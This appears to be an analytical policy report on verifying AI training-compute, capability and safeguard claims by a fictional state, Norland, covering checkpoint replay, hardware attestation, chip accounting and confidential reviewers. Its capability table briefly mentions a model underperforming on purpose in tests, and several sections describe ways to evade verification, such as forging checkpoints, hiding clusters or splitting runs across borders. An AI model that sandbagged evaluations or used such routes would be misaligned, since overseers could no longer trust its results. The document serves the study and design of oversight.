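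Reviewers can test the utilisation figure by calculating the training compute a second way. Training a typical language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each training token, so a model with 1 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens would need about 3.5×10^26 FLOP. Both inputs are trade secrets, but reviewers could read them on the developer's premises and report only whether the two methods agree.

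Baker, Kulp and colleagues add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a declared run should not look unnecessarily slow. If Norland claims 20% utilisation for a job that normally reaches 40%, reviewers should ask what else the chips were doing. But nobody yet has a reliable way to predict the best possible utilisation, or the matching power use, for a given job and cluster, and Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that need research.

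### Repeating samples of the run

At each step of training, the computer measures the model's errors on a batch of data and slightly adjusts the model's weights. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and other settings, so that they can resume training after a fault. Anyone who has two neighbouring checkpoints, the code, and the data used between them can repeat that part of the training and check whether the first checkpoint leads to the second.

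Jia and colleagues proposed this kind of check in 2021 and called it "proof-of-learning". Shavit suggested in 2023 that governments could use it to enforce rules on large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version in which inspectors also analyse logs from a sample of the chips.

The developer must not be able to invent checkpoints after learning which segments the reviewers want. It can prevent that suspicion by handing over a hash of each checkpoint during training. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the weights, but if the developer later changes the file, the hash no longer matches. *SciCheck* (2026), a prototype published in November, works as follows:

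1. The developer divides the run into segments and saves each one's starting checkpoint, its list of data batches, and its final weights.
2. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), it combines the hashes of that epoch's checkpoints into a single hash and records it on a public ledger.
3. A random number that did not exist until then, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, selects the segments to check.
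4. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the others.
5. The verifier confirms that the saved files match the recorded hash, repeats the selected segments, and measures how far each result is from the recorded weights.

Step 4 saves a great deal of storage. A checkpoint of a model with 1 trillion parameters takes roughly 12 terabytes, so 10,000 of them would fill 120,000 terabytes. But developers often train large language models on most of the data only once, so a scheme for frontier developers would have to select segments every day or week instead of every epoch.

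Repeated segments rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they do the arithmetic. *OVIG* (2026) notes that developers could make training exactly repeatable, but that this can raise the cost or change how they train. *SciCheck* therefore accepts a difference if it is small compared with how far the weights moved during the segment.

That tolerance might let a developer pass by constructing a series of checkpoints that lie close enough together, without having done the training. Baker and colleagues say reviewers would need further tests to catch such forgeries, and cite 2023 work by Choi and colleagues. One of those tests relies on the fact that a model remembers data it has just seen slightly better than older data. Methods for detecting forged code and data still need development, so passing a repeat test is good evidence against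 a careless lie but weaker evidence against a lie that a state has spent years preparing.

### How many segments to check

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and reviewers check *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of segments are falsified, reviewers who check 300 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified segment. That chance hardly depends on the total number of segments, so reviewers can check a very long run without repeating most of it. But if only 0.1% are falsified, the chance drops to 26%.

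The formula makes several assumptions:

- The developer committed to every segment before the random selection, and could not predict or influence it.
- Reviewers always recognise a false segment when they repeat it. If they miss half of them, the chance of success falls from 95% to 78%.
- Honest segments always pass. If 1% of them fail by accident, 300 checks of an honest developer will produce about three false alarms.
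- The list of segments covers the whole run.

The last assumption is the most important for Norland. A developer could leave out the first half of a run and present a half-trained model as the starting point. The later segments would all be genuine, so checking them would never reveal the missing half. Reviewers would have to confirm separately that the weights in the first checkpoint were random, as an untrained model's should be.

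Small changes are also hard to catch, because a developer might need very few training steps to teach a model something forbidden. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale computing for this reason. They think states could verify a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it.

Checking even a sample takes a lot of computing. If Norland's developer divided its run into 10,000 segments, 300 checks would repeat 3% of the work, or about 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. A review team with 1,000 similar chips would need about 300 days. With 100,000 shorter segments, the same 300 checks would take only 30 days, but the developer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints.

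The review team also needs somewhere to do this, since repeating a segment means loading the real weights. Baker and colleagues suggest a cluster that both sides help to guard. The reviewers supply and operate the chips, so they know nobody has rigged the results. The host controls what leaves the building, for instance by searching staff for storage devices and surrounding the room with metal to block radio signals. This is a building-sized version of the information barriers designed for nuclear warheads. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

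### Chips that sign records, and mathematical proofs

Reviewers would not need a separate cluster if they could trust the developer's own chips. Some AI chips already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. These chips also have Confidential Computing, which lets several parties give encrypted data to a program they have all examined and keeps the data hidden from everyone outside the program. Together, these features could produce a signed certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data. The UK's AI Security Institute has already used Confidential Computing in a pilot safety test with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

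The main problem is that a chip's owner can attack it at leisure. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's secure computing features in 2024. Engineers often can't repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government might also suspect a hidden weakness in any chip that a rival country designed or made.

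Several prototypes and designs from 2026 try to reduce how much reviewers must trust:

| Work | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| *Trusting What You Cannot See* | Repeats blocks of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) inside secure hardware | Depends on the security of that hardware |
| *AIBoMGen* | Hashes and signs training records automatically | Handles only simple tasks with tables and images |
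| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* | Records the data entering and leaving a cluster | A design, not a working device |

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for a customer to spread the checks over several secure machines, which would shorten the long wait for a review team. *AIBoMGen* (2026) shows that a system can keep a tamper-evident record as it trains, but reviewers still have to trust whoever runs the system to record the right job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a separate device on the network so that the checks don't rely on the AI chips, but it does not settle how to judge whether the recorded activity complied with an agreement.

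With a zero-knowledge proof, reviewers would not have to trust any hardware. This is a mathematical proof that somebody carried out a calculation correctly, and it reveals nothing else. In principle, Norland's developer could prove, without showing anyone the weights or data, that it had trained a model with a stated amount of compute.

Producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself. *OVIG* concludes that current systems are too costly and difficult for routine training of large models. Even if a proof needed only ten times as much computing as the training, proving Norland's 100-day run would take the same chips another 1,000 days. Zero-knowledge proofs may be more useful for small tasks, such as proving that secret figures add up to a published total.

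Another idea is to stop a run from starting unless every government involved has signed it with a cryptographic key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of this, and it is unclear what should happen if one government fails to respond. Under pledge-and-review, states are also unlikely to give each other such a veto.

### What states could do now

Scher and Thiergart's report and the one by Baker and colleagues are the fullest surveys of these methods, and they broadly agree about what is ready. Baker and colleagues, whose report is a working paper informed by 18 expert interviews, describe six "layers" of verification. Each would ideally be able to detect violations without the others:

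| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Needs much stronger security |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips | Needs new devices and ways to analyse the data |
| Power and other sensors | Meters estimate total work, and trusted chips repeat samples | Needs research and trusted clusters |
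| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Governments use their own spies and satellites | Already exists |

The three layers that rely on people are the most ready to use, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The three technical layers could eventually produce more precise results, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them for now.

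Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early start because physical access can often replace missing technology. Instead of waiting for chips that can securely report their own location, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. They could also limit connection speeds between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough for answering customers' questions but not for taking part in a large training run, which has to exchange far more data. Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing any code.

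However, these measures work only while inspectors are present, and a national AI report describes what has already happened. Cameras installed in December can't show what a cluster did in June. For past runs, reviewers would depend on the records the developer kept, so an agreement should require developers to start recording hashes before the first report is due. Recording them would take little effort and reveal almost nothing, even if states had not yet agreed who would check the files.

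### A draft agreement that gives two governments everything

States would have to agree who may see the evidence that all these methods produce. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give an unusually direct answer in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that greatly outperforms humans at all mental tasks. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit about 350 times smaller than Norland's run, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

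A new technical body would collect each developer's training code, data and compute estimate before a monitored run began. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The body could also have declared work repeated to check that operators had described it truthfully. To handle both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, the draft counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

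Article X requires the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, but also to give both the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, without filtering. Scher and colleagues expect each government to insist on reaching its own conclusions. One advantage of this arrangement is that neither government could accuse the body of hiding evidence from it. The IAEA's members, by contrast, see much less of the agency's evidence and have to rely more on its judgment.

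The drawback is that every other country would have to show its developers' secrets to the two governments best able to use them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that their agreement would give up America's lead in AI. The draft also seems to contradict itself. Countries are not supposed to gain access to models they did not train, but the technical body can demand copies of a model during and after training and must then pass on everything it receives. The ban on inspectors carrying data out of a training site would help only if the body kept its own copies there too.

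Inspections on demand also have a weakness, because the Executive Council would first have to approve them by consensus. Its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. No single country can do that under the chemical weapons treaty. The host would have 24 hours to grant access, much less time than under that treaty.

Unfiltered sharing might be acceptable under a ban, because the files would mostly describe training runs far smaller than today's largest. It would be much harder to accept in a pledge-and-review system that lets companies keep training frontier models. American and Chinese experts could instead review the files together at the site and take away only an agreed finding. Each government would then have its own witness to the review without getting a copy of the files.

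### Runs that nobody declared

Even a perfect check of Norland's declared run would not show that it was the largest. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to hide another run: doing undeclared work on a known cluster, or using an undeclared cluster. They point out that a cheat will choose whichever inspectors are less likely to detect. Even excellent checks on declared runs therefore add little if a hidden cluster is easy to build.

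For a known cluster, reviewers can account for the chips' time, much as nuclear inspectors account for material. Norland's 100,000 chips provide 36.5 million chip-days a year, and the declared run used 10 million. If the operator can show that the chips spent another 20 million answering customers' questions, that leaves 6.5 million chip-days, enough for a second run of about 2.2×10^26 FLOP. Some of the chips were probably idle or under repair, but reviewers should ask for evidence before accepting that explanation.

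Undeclared clusters become harder to find as they get smaller. Scher and colleagues rate how useful different methods would be to foreign inspectors, and these ratings are their own judgments rather than test results. The table adds how long a cluster of each size would take to repeat Norland's run:

| Number of H100s | Time needed | Satellite images | Power monitoring | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
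| 100,000 | 100 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 2.7 years | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 27 years | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 274 years | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |

A single cluster small enough to escape detection by satellite is therefore too slow for a run this size, but a state could link many of them. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could match Norland's cluster, and the chips at each site would draw only 3.5 megawatts, which could pass for a factory's power use. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to improve. They recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centres, partly because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

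But sales records don't include smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate, without giving a source, that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a run like Norland's.

Finally, a company can rent chips abroad. Norland's claim covers only training "on Norland's territory", so its largest developer could do a bigger run in another country without making the claim false. A run that spans a border is even easier to miss. If Norland and a neighbour each hosted half of a run of 3.5×10^26 FLOP, and both had promised to report runs above 2×10^26, each could say its share was below the threshold.

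An agreement could close this gap by requiring both the country that hosts the chips and the country where the developer is based to report every large run. Each country would report the size of the whole run and its own share of it, using a common reference number so that nobody counted the run twice. A mismatch between the two reports would give reviewers a reason to look further. This would not work if the host country had stayed outside the agreement, so members would also need to require their own companies to report any chips they rent there.

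## What reviewers could confirm about training, capabilities and safeguards

Technical checks on a training run are limited by the terms on which reviewers carry them out, and those terms vary greatly between fields. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that their access roughly matches that of the company's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

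The table compares this arrangement with four older ones. It leaves out the Hiroshima framework and the biological weapons returns because neither has reviewers.

| Case | Who chooses the reviewers | Access to secrets | Own measurements | What reviewers may publish | If the host refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | UN secretariat, mostly from government nominees | A favour | None | A full report without confidential data | No penalty |
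| Chemical weapons | OPCW, but hosts can reject individuals | A right, with managed access | Occasional samples | Mostly totals | Inspectors can record an "uncertainty" |
| Nuclear material | IAEA, but hosts can reject individuals | A right | Routine | Short conclusions about groups of countries | The agency can withhold its conclusion |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A right | Allowed since August 2026 | Information that is not validly confidential | Fines |
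| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | A favour | Tests of models | Its own findings, with narrow redactions | METR can say so publicly |

Governments gave inspectors a right to enter chemical and nuclear sites because a single country's hidden weapons programme could threaten its neighbours. A country that understates its emissions is a much less direct threat, so governments had less reason to insist on seeing each other's files. The EU can demand access because companies want to sell in its market. A hidden AI programme could be as threatening as a weapons programme, but states have so far agreed to even less than they did in the Paris Agreement.

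Reviewers with more access tend to publish less. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement publish a full report but see little confidential information. Nuclear inspectors see much more, but the public gets only a sentence about what they found. METR's terms at Anthropic are an exception, though Anthropic agreed to them voluntarily and chose METR as the reviewer.

The cases differ most in what happens after a refusal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a developer refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards allow. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal can count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. Treating a refusal that way would be too harsh under pledge-and-review, since a state may have a real military secret to protect. Reviewers should still publish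 that they could not confirm the claim, so that refusing is never better for a state than cooperating.

### Norland's three claims under each design

Norland, the fictional state from earlier sections, makes one claim about training, one about capabilities and one about safeguards. The tables below assume that every developer Norland names cooperates and that confidential reviewers can read records on site and run models with their filters off. They leave aside, for now, whether Norland has omitted anything.

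Norland's first claim is that its largest training run used 3.5×10^26 FLOP:

| Design | Level reached | What a reviewer could honestly publish | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Consistent | "The figure fits the stated number of chips and days, if the chips ran at about 40% of peak speed." | Norland invented the inputs or understated how hard the chips worked |
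| Confidential expert review | Documented, and partly measured if reviewers repeat samples of the run | "Purchase records, power bills and training logs support a figure between 3 and 4×10^26." | The developer forged logs or left out the start of the run |
| Aggregated disclosure | Consistent | "Three developers reported 6.0×10^26 in total, so no reported run was larger than that." | The largest run used 5.0×10^26 |

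Confidential review improves most on self-reporting here, because the developer would have to make several kinds of record agree.

The second claim is that no model passes Norland's threshold for biological-weapons capability:

| Design | Level reached | What a reviewer could honestly publish | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Consistent | "Norland named a threshold and tests, and reported no model that passed." | The tests were weak, or a developer left out a bad result |
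| Confidential expert review | Measured for the tests, documented for how the developer trained the model | "We tested these versions for three weeks with filters off, and none passed." | A model underperformed on purpose, or would pass with better tools |
| Aggregated disclosure | Consistent | "Developers reported that none of their 12 models passed." | One developer used a much easier test than the others |

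Brundage and colleagues offer a good sample conclusion for a short audit, which states that a three-week test found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This wording gives the length of the test and doesn't claim that the system lacks the ability. Reviewers should be equally careful about the threshold. As Baker and colleagues point out, showing that a model scored below a limit doesn't show that the limit was set correctly.

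The third claim is that every deployed frontier model has a working misuse filter:

| Design | Level reached | What a reviewer could honestly publish | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Consistent | "Each developer describes a filter for each model it lists." | A filter is weak, or the developer has switched it off |
| Confidential expert review | Measured on test days, documented for the rest of the year | "The filters blocked most of our requests, and the logs show no gaps." | The logs are wrong, or some customers have no filter |
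| Aggregated disclosure | Consistent | "Developers reported that their filters blocked 99% of dangerous requests." | One developer's filter hardly works |

The pooled figure for filters is especially misleading. Suppose Norland's three developers receive 90%, 9% and 1% of all dangerous requests. If the first two block 99.9% of the requests they receive and the third blocks only 10%, the combined rate is still 99%, but anyone looking for dangerous help would use the third developer's model.

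Pooled statements would be more reliable if reviewers had checked each developer first, but the evidence would then come from the confidential review.

### What Norland might have left out

Neither self-reporting nor aggregated disclosure can show that a list is complete, because both include only what Norland and its developers chose to report. Confidential reviewers can check the list for omissions if they have records from outside Norland.

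In the earlier example, exporters sold Norland 400,000 advanced chips. About 27,400 of them could repeat the declared run in a year, so reviewers would have to account for more than 93% of the chips to rule out a second run of that size, even if they ignored smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. A reviewer who had traced 380,000 could write, "We accounted for 95% of the chips that exporters sold to Norland and found no larger run."

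The same records could help with the other two claims, because a large training run usually means a model exists somewhere. But they wouldn't show a model trained abroad and copied into Norland. Taken literally, "no model on Norland's territory" also covers every model a resident has downloaded, which nobody could check. Norland should limit the claim to models its own developers trained with more than, say, 10^25 FLOP, so reviewers can look for each one.

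Even within a single company, it is easy to miss models. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the best-known product and overlook a riskier internal model or a special version for one customer. Their proposed scale has four levels of assurance:

| Level | Typical length | Could auditors detect an undisclosed training run? |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | No |
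| 2: moderate | At least several months | No |
| 3: high | Several years | Yes, if it is large and the auditors can account for the company's computing |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Yes, even if it is fairly small |

They describe only the fourth level as good enough for a treaty, and in January 2026 they thought neither of the top two levels was feasible yet. They hoped heavy investment would make the third feasible in early 2027 and the fourth later that year, though they called both dates uncertain. For now, reviewers can confirm that a declared run or model is as Norland describes it much more easily than they can confirm that there are no undeclared ones.

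### Objections to confidential review

Critics object that outsiders must trust a conclusion whose evidence they cannot see. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI agreed terms with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. By Apollo's account, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence behind its conclusions. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

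Developers reply that the alternative to confidential review is to publish nothing useful. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help criminals or competitors if published, so it is better for outsiders to read it and publish reasoned conclusions. Apollo can also tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's findings.

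A second team of reviewers would provide a better check. Brundage and colleagues propose that another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps, and that somebody should measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This would reveal careless or biased reviewers. But if a developer showed both teams the same misleading selection of files, they would probably make the same mistake.

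Rival states may refuse to admit each other's experts. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors in a data centre could learn what hardware it contains, how the owner protects it, and where it is vulnerable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War. The first agreements, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites and other intelligence instead.

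The two works also suggest ways to reduce the problem. Inspectors could check the monitoring equipment for tampering by examining only randomly chosen chips or racks, and rivals could develop that equipment together so that both trust it. The Soviet Union did eventually accept American inspectors, under a 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles. But that took decades, and the methods that Scher and Thiergart consider most ready for AI depend on physical access.

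A state might instead use its own reviewers and let foreign experts question them. This would be harder in China, where independent assessment of AI is much rarer than in the United States, according to Brundage and colleagues. The US government would have little reason to trust a Chinese reviewer with no record of criticising a Chinese developer.

Even honest reviewers can have secrets stolen from them. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later searched METR's online systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but its staff now have access to much more valuable information at Anthropic. To protect confidential information, reviewers can leave evidence on the developer's premises and use "clean teams", as companies do in mergers. Members of these teams may read confidential files but take no part in decisions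 where the information would create a conflict of interest.

Strict secrecy can make reviews better informed as well as safer. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA has benefited from satellite images and documents that governments gave it, including evidence about Iran's undeclared enrichment. Governments would be less willing to share such material with an AI review body that leaked.

Capture is harder to prevent than theft because a reviewer who wants to be invited back may soften a report without anyone noticing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its review, and the two companies already run a joint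 business group.

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a payment system that doesn't run through the company under review. Several of them work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing. That interest makes their case for audits less persuasive, but it doesn't weaken their advice on independence, which would restrict their own employers.

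An agreement between states could solve part of the problem by letting a secretariat choose reviewers and pay them from members' contributions. But a large contributor might then pressure the secretariat, as the World Bank's *Doing Business* scandal shows.

Finally, few people are both qualified and independent. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. They would bar only the people leading an audit from owning shares in the company being audited, and have other auditors disclose theirs. Former employees could do narrow technical work, and universities could supply more staff.

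Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that METR's team is large enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and compared them with the larger teams of examiners who work inside big banks. His company sells security services, but his point is sound. Six people can investigate a few questions well, and they should list the questions they didn't get to.

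Money is probably a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit lasting several months would cost about $1 million or more. At that price, reviewing Norland's three developers would cost at least $3 million. METR alone raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026.

### Keeping up with new models

The Paris rules allow about 12 months for a review. If a new model took the lead every seven weeks, this would happen about seven times during one review. Even METR's first review of Anthropic took ten weeks.

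The mismatch matters more for filters, which can change overnight, than for the compute used in a finished run. Brundage and colleagues suggest three speeds of review:

- Reviewers examine slow-moving subjects, such as a company's management and security, once or twice a year.
- A training run, release or serious incident triggers an extra review.
- Software continuously monitors things that change quickly, such as how a deployed model responds.

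They also want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and to lapse when any of those conditions changes. METR already does something similar. When Anthropic revised its February 2026 risk report, METR issued an updated review and promised another if further changes affected its opinion.

States would have to choose carefully what triggers a review, because one held at public release would come too late to reveal many problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Better triggers would be the start of a training run above an agreed size, the first internal use of the resulting model, and a serious incident. Since a developer could choose not to report any of these, reviewers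 should also be able to start a review themselves, for example when chip sales don't match a report.

Standing reviewers, who stay at a developer between reviews, could notice these events without waiting for an announcement. But people who share an office with a developer's staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them, so a review body should rotate its reviewers.

The current trials are modest. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

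### Combining the three designs

An AI agreement could combine these designs, using each where it works best. Norland would publish its own report every year and file the exact figures under seal. Reviewers would be stationed at its largest developer and visit the others after a triggering event. For each claim, they would publish the level of confirmation, the date and model version, and anything they had asked for but not seen. The secretariat could then add up the checked compute figures from all member states to show the overall trend.

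Brundage and colleagues suggest giving regulators the full audit report and the public a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Other governments could receive the same summary, since somebody would probably leak a more detailed version.

Norland would also need to rewrite its claims so that reviewers could support them:

| Original claim | A version that reviewers might confirm |
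|---|---|
| The largest training run used 3.5×10^26 FLOP | Reviewers found no run above 4×10^26 FLOP and accounted for 95% of the advanced chips sold to Norland |
| No model passes the biological-weapons threshold | No model that Norland's developers trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and that reviewers could find, passed the agreed tests in October 2026 |
| Every deployed frontier model has a working misuse filter | The filters on three named models blocked most expert attacks in four unannounced tests, and the developers' logs show no gaps |

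Norland may prefer its original wording, which sounds more reassuring, and a government that has already published a sweeping statement will be reluctant to narrow it. The agreement should therefore set the form of the claims before the first reports are due.
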